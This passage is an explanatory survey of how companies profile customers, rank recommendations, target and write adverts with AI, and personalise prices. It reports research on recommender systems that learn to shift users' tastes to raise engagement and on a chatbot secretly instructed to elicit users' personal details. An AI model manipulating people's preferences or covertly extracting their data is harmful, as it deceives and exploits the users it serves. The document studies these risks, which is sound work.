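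Personality remains harder to infer, and the result depends heavily on the method. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 people, averaging about 3,000 words each. Simply asking an LLM for scores worked poorly. After further training on other participants' questionnaire results, a model reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness in its better run, while openness was generally hard to predict. The sample pooled firefighters, patients, students and others, who answered different questions, so the model may have picked up partly on which group a speaker belonged to. (Whether adverts matched to personality sell more is a separate question.)

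### What conversation adds

People reveal a great deal about themselves to chatbots without meaning to. Zaman and Garimella examined 1.24 million messages before removing anything and found personal information in 34.5% of them, most often about work, education, habits or state of mind. Direct statements of age or gender were rare. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), points out that a chatbot could also prompt people to reveal things that are useful for targeting them. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a friendly chatbot that had secret instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. It got 59% of these right, but the "users" were also GPT-4, playing invented people and instructed not to give the answers away.

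Political campaigns now also gather data through conversation. NPR reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) that texting bots record what each voter wants from a representative, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Firms that sell the bots say their clients are reluctant to disclose that they use them. A human usually writes the first text, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs such bots, said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means only 0.5–2% of the people contacted have long conversations, and they are probably more interested in politics or angrier than their neighbours. A campaign that treated their answers as the views of the whole district could badly misjudge what its voters want.

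Some chatbots also keep notes from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about users in the same four countries up to February 2026. More than 95% of the entries followed messages with no recognisable request to remember anything.

### Where profiling fails

Errors in profiles follow patterns. The LLM in Zaman and Garimella's study failed to identify half of the women, mostly labelling them as men, and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Its written explanations treated technical questions as a sign of being male, technical skill as Western and fluent English as American. A Pakistani woman who writes software is therefore likely to get a profile with several errors, and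 she will normally have no chance to correct them.

Other profiles were once accurate but are now out of date. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits, so a question about a few bad nights might become a note that the user has insomnia. Advertising systems can also be slow to change. Yandex's long-history vector uses data about two days old, and the company may recompute it only once a week for less active users, though the vector built from recent actions partly makes up for the delay. *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that each day's vector at Pinterest is 80% the previous day's and 20% new. About half of the vector (0.8³ = 0.51) therefore still comes from the one three days earlier. This mixture predicted best of those the engineers tried. Most people change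 slowly, so a system tuned for average accuracy will work worst for the few whose lives have just changed, such as a woman who still sees adverts for couples' holidays the week after her husband's death.

Even an up-to-date probability is an average over similar people. Person B's 18% means that, of 100 people with data similar to B's, 18 will buy the tent after seeing the advert and 82 will not. If the advert puts nobody off, ten of the 18 would have bought it anyway and eight buy because of it. The system cannot identify those eight, so it treats all 100 alike.

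The advertising company Criteo has released data from a trial with about 14 million users. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, ranked these users by predicted uplift and found that the top fifth accounted for 77.7% of the extra conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted). This ranking is very useful for choosing an audience, but only 1.9% of users had an estimate precise enough to say with 95% confidence that the advert made them more likely to act.

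Uplift is hard to learn because most adverts have tiny effects. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) reports that in Criteo's trial, 0.31% of people assigned to see the advert converted, compared with 0.20% of the rest. At those rates, a trial needs roughly 15,000 people in each group before the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero, and that gives only the average effect across everyone. Measuring the effect separately for a hundred types of customer would take about a hundred times as many people.

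Ordinary sales records cannot replace trials, because they don't show what the same customers would have done without the advert. Trials cost money, since the company has to withhold adverts it expects to be profitable, and their results go out of date. Snap discarded any trial that had ended more than 180 days earlier or had fewer than 10,000 people in its control group. A shop with a few thousand customers could not run a trial that met this standard. It has to target likely buyers or rely on scores that a platform has learned from other companies' customers.

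## How recommendation rankings change what people buy

An online shop may stock thousands of lamps, but a phone screen can show only a few at a time. The shop's recommender system determines which ones a customer sees first, and this can change what she buys. Some shops also display a rating next to each product, which can affect how much she likes the product.

### From catalogue to screen

Suppose a customer searches a shop's app for a desk lamp. A large recommender system usually handles her request in stages. It first retrieves a few hundred candidates quickly, for example by picking lamps that people with similar histories bought. A slower model scores each candidate for her. The system then re-ranks the list for qualities that the individual scores don't capture, such as variety. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized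 Re-ranking*, proposed using this step to bring in less popular products, which many systems rarely or never recommend. Finally, the app shows her the top of the list and records what she clicks, buys and ignores, and the company trains the next version of the model on those records.

Companies rank recommendations in different ways. At Netflix, one algorithm chooses and orders the rows of the homepage and others order the titles within each row, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Netflix engineers also decide how much a play, a long viewing or a thumbs-up counts in training. The furniture retailer Wayfair shows new visitors its bestsellers, and can personalise the order once it has some browsing history.

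The company also decides what the score rewards. A simple rule that takes account of both the customer and the shop is:

score = predicted relevance + w × margin

The margin is the shop's profit on a sale, in pounds, and w is the weight the shop gives the margin. The table applies the rule to three invented lamps.

| Lamp | Relevance | Margin | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.005 | Score if w = 0.02 |
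|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | £4 | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.78 | £10 | 0.78 | **0.83** | 0.98 |
| C | 0.60 | £25 | 0.60 | 0.725 | **1.10** |

Lamp B overtakes A once w exceeds about 0.0033, because B is only 0.02 less relevant and earns £6 more. This swap leaves the customer only slightly worse off. When w is 0.02, the lamps appear in the reverse of the order that suits her best. She is unlikely to notice either change, because the page shows three desk lamps either way.

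In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large online retailer's rankings to infer what its algorithm was optimising for, and found that it gave some weight to profitability.

### What a better position is worth

Products at the top of a page get more clicks partly because they are better and partly because they are at the top. Separating the two effects requires changing the products' positions at random. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) did this on a telecoms company's video-on-demand service. For six months, they randomised the price and screen position of recommended films for more than 600,000 households. Higher prices put people off less when a film was towards the left of the screen, where people in that country start reading. A company can exploit this by putting its most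 profitable films there.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated what such a company would do. Consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay, was 8.44% lower under the most profitable order than under the order that was best for customers. For some sets of films the loss reached 28.7%. However, the most profitable order was no worse for customers than several common recommender systems, because those do not maximise consumer surplus either. The effect of position on price sensitivity weakened during the experiment, perhaps because households learned that a prominent film was not always a good one.

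*Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024), a trial for the British government, compared four ways of ranking a shop's products. The trial asked 8,009 people what they wanted from a pair of headphones and how much they would pay, then sent them to a simulated shop with 432 pairs. Some people saw the products in random order, and others saw the best match for their stated preferences first. A "commercial" ranking favoured products that cost more than the best match but still broadly suited the person. The last ranking used household income instead of preferences and budgets.

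| Ranking | Chose their best match | Average spending compared with the price of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Best match first | 19% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Income-based | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

The order mattered, but about four in five people passed over the best match even when it came first. Of all the participants who missed their best match, 43% did not want to switch when they saw it, so the researchers' scoring was an imperfect guide to what people wanted. Participants were also not spending real money, and people may be more careful when they are.

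### How popular products stay popular

Position also affects the data a system learns from. Suppose two lamps are equally good, and any lamp in first place gets clicks from 10% of visitors, while any lamp in tenth place gets clicks from 1%. After 10,000 visits, the lamp that happened to start first has 1,000 clicks and the one that started tenth has 100. A system that only counts clicks will treat the first lamp as ten times as attractive and keep it in first place, where it will collect still more clicks.

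Engineers can correct for this by estimating how many clicks a position would bring to any product, or by occasionally showing products at random, as Netflix does. But the system still has little data on products that few people have tried, so it tends to recommend popular ones instead.

Better technology seems to weaken this bias towards popular titles without removing it. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. A control group kept the original recommender system, while the other group got every update. The updates moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones, but the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing.

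### How much recommendations add

Companies often count every click on a recommendation as caused by the recommender system. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) illustrates the flaw with a shopper who is buying winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. She may well have wanted a hat already and would have searched for one without the link.

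"Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data" (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) examines days when a product's traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly constant. Suppose a television appearance takes a book from 20 visits a day to 520, and clicks on the recommendations next to it rise by 15. Steady direct visits suggest that interest in the recommended books hasn't otherwise changed, so the recommendations produce about 3 clicks per 100 extra visits. If the page normally gets 12 clicks per 100 visits, about nine of those come from people who would have found the other books anyway.

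Sharma and colleagues used the browsing histories of 2.1 million people, shared in 2013 and 2014, to study more than 4,000 Amazon products whose traffic rose suddenly. They estimated that at least 75% of the visits that came through recommendations would have happened anyway. About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations, so recommendations caused only about 8% of visits. The estimate covers page views, not purchases, and only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every customer. It is close to the result of a randomised experiment they cite, in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by 5–9%.

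There is a similar gap at Netflix, where about 80% of viewing starts from a recommendation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of two million American users' choices to estimate how other ways of recommending titles would change viewing, measured by how often people watch anything on a given day. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16%, recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut it by 12%, and a personalised method that Netflix used about ten years earlier would cut it by 4%.

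The 12% estimate of the personalisation effect comes from a model, but the researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment in which they randomly made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so the effect may be a different size in shops.

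People are far more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch the same title without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues use the model to attribute 51% of this gap to interest the chosen viewers already had, 7% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% to Netflix choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

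Further improvements to recommendations now bring small gains. In the 2025 experiment, two months of updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%, the number of different titles people watched by 1.2%, and thumbs-up ratings by 0.57%. People found more titles they liked, but the average title they watched was no better than before.

### Less searching and better matches

A recommendation can save customers trouble even when it links to something they would have found anyway, such as a hat for a woman buying gloves. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) analyses a field experiment in which each visit to a recommended product's page replaced 0.14 pages of keyword search and 0.63 pages of category browsing. The paper estimates the total benefit of the recommendations at 3.8% of sales. The retailer kept two-thirds of that as extra revenue, and customers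 got the rest through lower prices.

Personalised rankings can also help people find things that suit them. In an experiment with 9 million people from January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair showed some customers personalised rankings and others bestseller rankings. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report that customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns show what people think of a purchase once it is in their home, but only crudely, since many people will keep a mediocre product to avoid the effort of sending it back.

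Much of this benefit depends on personal data. When Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each customer's browsing, its accuracy fell by nearly half, and the loss to consumers in their model was 19%. The algorithm went back to favouring popular products, which particularly hurt customers who care most about price.

A ranking that gives some weight to profit can still leave customers better off. Donnelly and colleagues studied a randomised experiment in which a retailer introduced personalised rankings. Customers who saw them searched and bought more than those who saw a bestseller list. According to the researchers' model, consumer surplus rose substantially even though the algorithm favoured profitable products. They suggest that a retailer may put customers' interests first to retain them. This gives it a reason to keep the weight on profit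 low, but a weaker one if customers have nowhere else to go or cannot tell that the ranking has become worse.

Personalisation may be especially useful when supply is limited. If a public list names the ten best holiday cottages, everyone tries to book the same ten and most people fail. In the basic model of *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), public rankings of scarce goods don't make the average person better off, because one person's gain is another's loss. Personalised recommendations do, because they send people with different tastes to different cottages.

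Estimates of consumer surplus generally take people's preferences as given and measure how well they are satisfied. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much viewers benefit from the effects they find, because recommendations could affect choices in several ways, such as by changing how much people value a product, and these have different implications for welfare.

### Ratings that change what people like

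In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and his colleagues, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), people rated a television programme straight after watching it. Some had first seen the rating that a recommender system supposedly predicted they would give. Their own ratings shifted towards that number, an effect known as anchoring. The more the researchers distorted the prediction, the further people's ratings moved.

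The researchers' slides, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems*, describe an experiment that raised or lowered a real system's predictions by 1.5 points. In another, which used invented ratings, showing people a low rating significantly reduced the scores they gave compared with showing no rating, but showing a high one did not significantly raise them. The displayed rating also had no significant effect when people had reason to think the system was unreliable, so they were apparently treating it as information and not just echoing it.

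Displayed ratings also affect what people will pay. In three experiments for *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, the same group asked a total of 169 college students to price digital songs, according to an article that Low (2018) reposted. In the first experiment, the star ratings were random, but participants thought they were personal predictions. Each extra star raised the price people offered by 10–15% (Carlson School of Management, *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences*, 2015). Ratings still influenced prices in the last experiment, where everyone had to listen to a sample of the song before pricing it.

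A displayed rating that changes how much someone likes a film matters more for autonomy than a ranking that only changes what she clicks. If a ranking leads her to a dull film, she can find it dull and be warier next time. But if a rating makes the film seem better to her, it has influenced the judgement she would use to spot the mistake. She may sincerely endorse her choice, which would pass the test of autonomy that Frankfurt and Dworkin propose. If she would change her mind on learning that the rating was random, however, her choice fails Christman's test.

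Showing users a predicted rating can also hide the system's errors, because the prediction can influence the rating used to check it. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the app predicts four and a half and she then gives it four. The company records an error of half a star, when the real error was one and a half. It then trains the system on her inflated rating and recommends more films of the same kind. The Carlson School describes a similar self-perpetuating cycle among users of music services.

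Someone who has never heard a song can reasonably offer more for it if a normally accurate system predicts that she will like it. This justification is weaker once she has heard the song or watched the whole programme. But these experiments measured ratings and prices within a single session, so they do not show that anybody's taste changed for long.

The effect does not depend on personal data. *Understanding Effects of Personalized vs Aggregate Ratings* (2016) found that the average rating from other customers shifted people's judgements about as much as a personal prediction did. When people saw both, the effects were not additive, and the personal prediction had more influence. Showing people a short list of top recommendations may reduce or remove the bias. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that replacing numbers with graphics reduced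 it but did not remove it. A shop could therefore leave out the predicted star ratings and keep the benefits of its ranking.

### When changing tastes pays

A recommender system could also change people's preferences over months through what it shows them. Suppose a viewer watches six hours a week when her streaming service recommends varied documentaries. If it recommends only true-crime serials, she watches three hours a week for the first three weeks, then acquires a taste for them and watches nine. A system trained to maximise this week's viewing will recommend documentaries. But over ten weeks, documentaries bring 60 hours of viewing and serials bring 72 (3 × 3 + 7 × 9), so a system trained to maximise viewing over that period can learn to recommend the serials, although nobody designed it to change her taste and it may contain no explicit measure of her taste.

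*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) used simulated users to show that a recommender trained for engagement can shift people's tastes. In one set of results, a system trained only for engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users had by then, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they had started with. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences changed these scores to 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty lowered the engagement score by about 30%, but the recommendations suited users' original tastes much better. Original tastes are not always the right standard, since people are often glad to have acquired a new one, so the study also judged the systems by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The system without the penalty did badly on that measure too.

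Simulated users change their tastes according to rules that researchers write, so these results show what a system could learn to do if real people's tastes shifted similarly. There appears to be no published field experiment in which a commercial recommender system raised engagement by changing what people wanted. The incentive is realistic enough, since Netflix trains its system on plays and thumbs-up ratings as signs that subscribers will stay long term. But its 2025 experiment measured what people watched, and someone who starts watching more true crime may have acquired a new taste or found something she would always have liked. To tell these apart, a company could randomly assign people to systems trained for short-term or long-term engagement, give both groups the same unpersonalised menu months later, and compare what they choose.

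## Targeted adverts and personalised prices

A recommendation ranking only influences people who are already in the shop. To reach anyone else, the shop usually has to buy adverts, and an advertising platform largely decides who sees them. A shop can also use what it knows about a customer to decide what to charge her.

### How an advert wins its place

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, states what it wants people to do, describes an audience, and sets a budget and a bid. Whenever someone in that audience could see an advert, Meta runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at her. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain that the winner is the advert with the highest total value, which need not be the one with the highest bid. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the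 formula as:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants. The quality term depends partly on how people have reacted to the advert so far. Suppose a sofa company bids £20 for a purchase and a lamp shop bids £12, and both want to reach Ana and Ben.

| Person | Advertiser | Bid | Estimated action rate | Quality | Total value |
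|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sofa company | £20 | 0.5% | £0.01 | £0.110 |
| Ana | Lamp shop | £12 | 1.2% | £0.02 | **£0.164** |
| Ben | Sofa company | £20 | 1.0% | £0.01 | **£0.210** |
| Ben | Lamp shop | £12 | 0.6% | £0.02 | £0.092 |

Ana sees the lamp advert, although the sofa company bid far more. It would have to bid over £30.80 to reach her. Ben sees the sofa advert. Neither advertiser asked for people like Ana or Ben, and neither will learn why the platform showed its advert to one and not the other. The platform's automatic choice of which people within an advertiser's audience see an advert is called delivery optimisation.

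The action rate estimates how likely someone is to act, not how much the advert raises that likelihood, so the auction can favour people who would have bought the lamp anyway. The rate also depends on the goal the advertiser chose. If the lamp shop asks for clicks instead of purchases, the platform will look for people who click a lot, who may not be people who buy lamps.

### Why two versions of an advert reach different people

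Advertisers often compare two versions of an advert in what platforms call an A/B test. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) imagine a landscaper who wants to know whether to sell her gardens as beautiful or as sustainable. The platform randomly splits her audience in two and makes each half eligible to see a different advert. But within each half, the platform still uses an auction to show the advert to the people it predicts will respond. The sustainability advert may go mostly to people who comment on nature photos, and the beauty advert to people who like crafts and decorating.

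With some invented click rates, this can reverse the result.

| Advert | Nature lovers who click | Decorators who click | Who sees it | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6% | 2% | 20% nature lovers, 80% decorators | 2.8% |
| Sustainability | 5% | 1% | 80% nature lovers, 20% decorators | 4.2% |

The beauty advert works better on both groups, but the sustainability advert scores higher in the landscaper's report. If she then prints the sustainability message on leaflets, which no algorithm delivers, she will be using the weaker message. She can't correct the figures, because the platform breaks results down by age and gender at most, not by the finer categories it used to choose who saw each advert. When Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment adverts for the city of Detroit, even the share of women who saw an advert varied with its content.

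Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, measured how common this is. They compared the people who saw each version in 181,890 A/B tests, using basic facts such as age and the 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise each user for advertising. About 22% of the differences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 "lift" tests, which compare an advert with no advert, only 0.16% did. A lift test runs the same auction for both groups, but when the advert wins for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up instead, so the two groups contain the same sorts of people.

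Meta's researchers regard the imbalance in A/B tests as intentional, which is reasonable for many advertisers. If they plan to keep advertising on Facebook, they want to know how each advert does with the audience Facebook will find for it. But the imbalance is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the words themselves persuaded people. Burtch and colleagues report that it disappears when both versions have identical settings for budget, bidding, targeting and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions. They found 17 more by searching two years of records and ran one of their own. The results are encouraging, but 21 tests are a small basis for a general claim.

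### The dispute over personality-matched adverts

The best-known evidence that tailored adverts sell more comes from Facebook, and it has this weakness. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. They used a database of users who had taken a personality test to pick pages popular with people at either end of a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

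In the first campaign, extraverted and introverted audiences of women saw beauty adverts written for either extraverts or introverts. The second used the same design for a crossword app, but divided people by openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. The third advertised a puzzle game to a single audience, fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. Some saw the company's usual text, which promised "intense action", and others saw a gentler text about winding down after a hard day.

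| Campaign | Outcome | Matched or tailored advert | Comparison advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Purchases per 100,000 people reached | 15.1 | 9.8 (mismatched) |
| Crossword app | Installs per 100,000 | 661 | 507 (mismatched) |
| Puzzle game | Installs per 100,000 | 374 | 324 (usual text) |

The first row is the source of the often-repeated claim that matching raises purchases by about 50%. That increase amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. The study compared matched adverts with mismatched ones rather than neutral ones, which may exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. In the crossword campaign, the whole effect came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the advert written for them, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

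In a 2018 letter to the journal, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had decided who saw each advert, and had not done so at random. Within the extraverted audience, the people who saw the extraverted advert might therefore already have been keener to buy than those who saw the introverted one. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. In the original paper, the effects remained after they had controlled for age in the first campaign, and for age and gender in the second.

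The objection seems to deserve more weight than it gets in the reply. As Braun and Schwartz point out, groups can match in age and gender and still differ in the traits that the algorithm uses. The published figures show signs of uneven delivery. In the low-openness audience, the matched crossword advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. The auction clearly delivered the two adverts differently, though this doesn't prove that they reached different kinds of people. In the beauty campaign, the click rate was 0.33% for both matched and mismatched adverts, but 4.6% of those who clicked on a matched advert went on to buy, compared with 3.0% for a mismatched one. The matched message could have caused this difference, but so could an algorithm that showed it to people who were more likely to buy.

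Another problem with the puzzle game result is that an advert about relaxing might be a better advert for a puzzle game, whoever sees it. Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this was not the only reason it did better. Overall, the campaigns show that an advertiser who wrote for a personality type and let Facebook deliver the adverts got more sales, but not how much of the gain came from matching the message to the reader's personality.

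### Tailoring or better writing?

A retailer that messages its own customers can avoid the auction, because it decides who gets which message. *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar of more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. Personalised videos made with AI drew more clicks than either a generic video or personalised images, which suggests that both the tailoring and the video format helped. The results do not establish that the videos increased sales.

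Other tests of tailoring are less favourable. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) reports a field test on 3,000 search keywords that compared generic adverts with adverts an LLM wrote to fit the person's search. The tailored adverts had slightly higher click rates on both phones and computers, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. A search term also indicates what someone wants much more directly than her personality does.

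Adverts matched to personality do better when researchers ask people for their opinions. In a 2024 experiment, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated iPhone adverts that an LLM had written for different personalities. After seeing an advert aimed at extraverts, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion, a fairly typical difference between two people, said they would pay $33 more for the phone, though nobody actually had to pay.

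*LLM-Generated Ads* (December 2025) tested both tailored and untailored adverts, but in separate experiments. In the first, 400 people chose among one-line adverts for an invented phone, written by GPT-3.5 or by humans to suit readers high in openness or in neuroticism, the tendency to worry. The LLM's adverts got 51.1% of the choices and the human ones 48.9%, effectively a tie. Since both sets were tailored, this result doesn't show whether tailoring works.

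People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the LLM's "open" advert, compared with 3.69 for everyone else, which hints that the match worked. But open people may be more interested in new phones whatever the advert says, and the study did not compare their reactions with those to a neutral advert. Matching on neuroticism seemed, if anything, to backfire. People high in neuroticism rated their intention to buy at 3.77 and others at 4.15, though this difference could be chance. Playing on anxious people's fears may make them more cautious.

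The second experiment, which used no tailoring, showed 800 people one advert made by AI and one made by humans. Both were complete adverts with text and a picture, and both used the same general persuasion technique. People chose the AI advert 59.1% of the time. The AI adverts did best when they appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the product's popularity (62.5%), and had no real advantage when they claimed that time was running out (51.5%). People who liked them tended to praise the colours and the professional, inspiring wording. The AI adverts' advantage was larger than in the first experiment (51.1%), even though they used no personal data. But the difference doesn't measure the advantage of general persuasion over tailoring, because the second experiment also used much newer models and added pictures.

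Results from live advertising also suggest that AI can raise responses without tailoring. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text. Meta's engineers collected past adverts that differed only in their wording, and trained a model to predict which wording got more clicks. They then trained an LLM to write text that this model scored highly. In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new LLM or an older one that had learned by imitating good adverts. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the new one. The LLM learned from the clicks of millions of people but wrote the same text for all of them. (The auction still chose who saw each text, so some of the gain may have come from text that helped Facebook find likelier clickers.)

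AI has an advantage partly because it can produce many versions of a message cheaply, so a company can test them and keep the best. In the field experiment in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), AI had refined all six of the most-opened messages, and people opened the best of them 45.1% more often than the best human one. In experiments on charity appeals, Caffier and colleagues also found that an LLM outperformed human writers, whether or not the appeals were tailored.

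AI adverts do not always outperform human-made ones. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied 16 billion showings of adverts from about 7,000 advertisers on the platform Taboola. According to MediaPost, viewers clicked on AI adverts in 0.76% of showings and on human-made ones in 0.65%, but the two performed about equally under tight statistical controls. The AI adverts that did best were those that did not look AI-made. In tests at New York University, labelling adverts as AI-made cut clicks by 31.5% (Rijo, 2026, *AI ad labels cut clicks 31.5% as IAB issues disclosure framework*). For video, human-made adverts still did better in October 2026. The research company Ipsos showed adverts to 3,000 viewers and found that human-made ones had a 14% stronger short-term effect and a 17% stronger long-term one (Российская газета, 2026, *Человек или нейросеть*).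 By contrast, INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an AI system whose pictures drew more clicks than human designers' work.

On this evidence, most of the gain from LLM-written adverts comes from better writing and from testing many versions. Tailoring makes a smaller and less reliable contribution. Personal data is still very important to advertisers, but mainly for deciding who sees an advert. Marketing professor Jake Teeny likewise said in Kellogg Insight in May 2026 that AI was for now more useful for targeting people than for personalising messages.

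### What personalised pricing does to buyers

A seller can also personalise the price. Suppose three people want the same online course, which costs nothing to supply to one more person. One would pay up to £10, another up to £7 and the last up to £4. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, a price of £10 brings in £10, £7 brings in £14 and £4 brings in £12. The seller therefore charges £7 and sells two courses. The buyer who would have paid £10 gets a surplus of £3.

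If the seller knows the most each person would pay, it can charge them £10, £7 and £4. It then sells three courses for a total of £21, and the buyers get no surplus. The result is different if the data is less precise.

| Whom the seller can tell apart | Prices for the £10, £7 and £4 buyers | Courses sold | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £7, £7, £7 | 2 | £14 | £3 |
| The £4 buyer from the other two | £7, £7, £4 | 3 | £18 | £3 |
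| The £10 buyer from the other two | £10, £4, £4 | 3 | £18 | £3 |
| Everyone | £10, £7, £4 | 3 | £21 | £0 |

A student discount works like the second row. The seller earns more, one more person gets the course, and nobody pays more than before. In the third row, total surplus is the same, but some shifts from the keenest buyer to the middle one. Personalised pricing can therefore help some customers at the expense of others. More precise data tends to help the seller most once the seller can tell what each person would pay.

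Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested this with real customers in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). ZipRecruiter, an American website where businesses advertise jobs, normally charged new small-business customers $99 a month. In 2015 it showed them randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399. The researchers used the results to estimate how demand varied with the information each business gave when it registered. They then calculated a price for each business and tested personalised prices in a second experiment.

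"Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare" estimated that personalised prices would raise ZipRecruiter's profits by 86% compared with charging every customer $99. Most of that gain did not need personal data, because ZipRecruiter had been charging too little and the best single price would have raised profits by 55%. Personalised prices would have raised profits 19% above that level. Compared with the best single price, they would have left customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% would have paid less. The losses would have fallen on the businesses willing to pay most. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and households buying groceries may respond differently, especially if they find out that prices are personalised.

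### How common personalised prices are

Showing that companies have the tools for personalised pricing is much easier than showing that they use them. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing technology to explain their practices. Its staff published initial findings in January 2025. The companies could use details such as a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket. They had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothes shops. The staff illustrated the practices with hypothetical examples, so the findings do not show how often customers paid different prices.

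In one of these examples, a shop that had identified someone as a new parent could put more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. She would pay more because of her profile, even though each thermometer's price was the same for every customer. Rules that apply only to prices would not cover this practice. Rijo reported in August 2026 that the FTC was targeting personalised pricing.

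In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a study of prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery company. They had 437 volunteers in four American cities look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data, and later that month it stopped testing different prices.

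If that is right, the volunteers had found price experiments, not personalised prices. The distinction matters less than Instacart implies, because a company can learn what different people will pay by charging them random prices, as ZipRecruiter did in its first experiment. But a company can also use such a test to find a single better price to charge everybody, and the volunteers' results cannot show which Instacart was trying to do.

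### A worse offer or an influence on the choice?

A personalised price mainly changes a person's options. The keenest buyer in the example wants the course as much at £10 as at £7 and can reason about it just as well, but she has a worse offer to accept or refuse. The £4 buyer has gained an option, since the single price was too high for her. Most theories of manipulation would give little reason to object in either case, though both buyers might reasonably ask whether the prices are fair.

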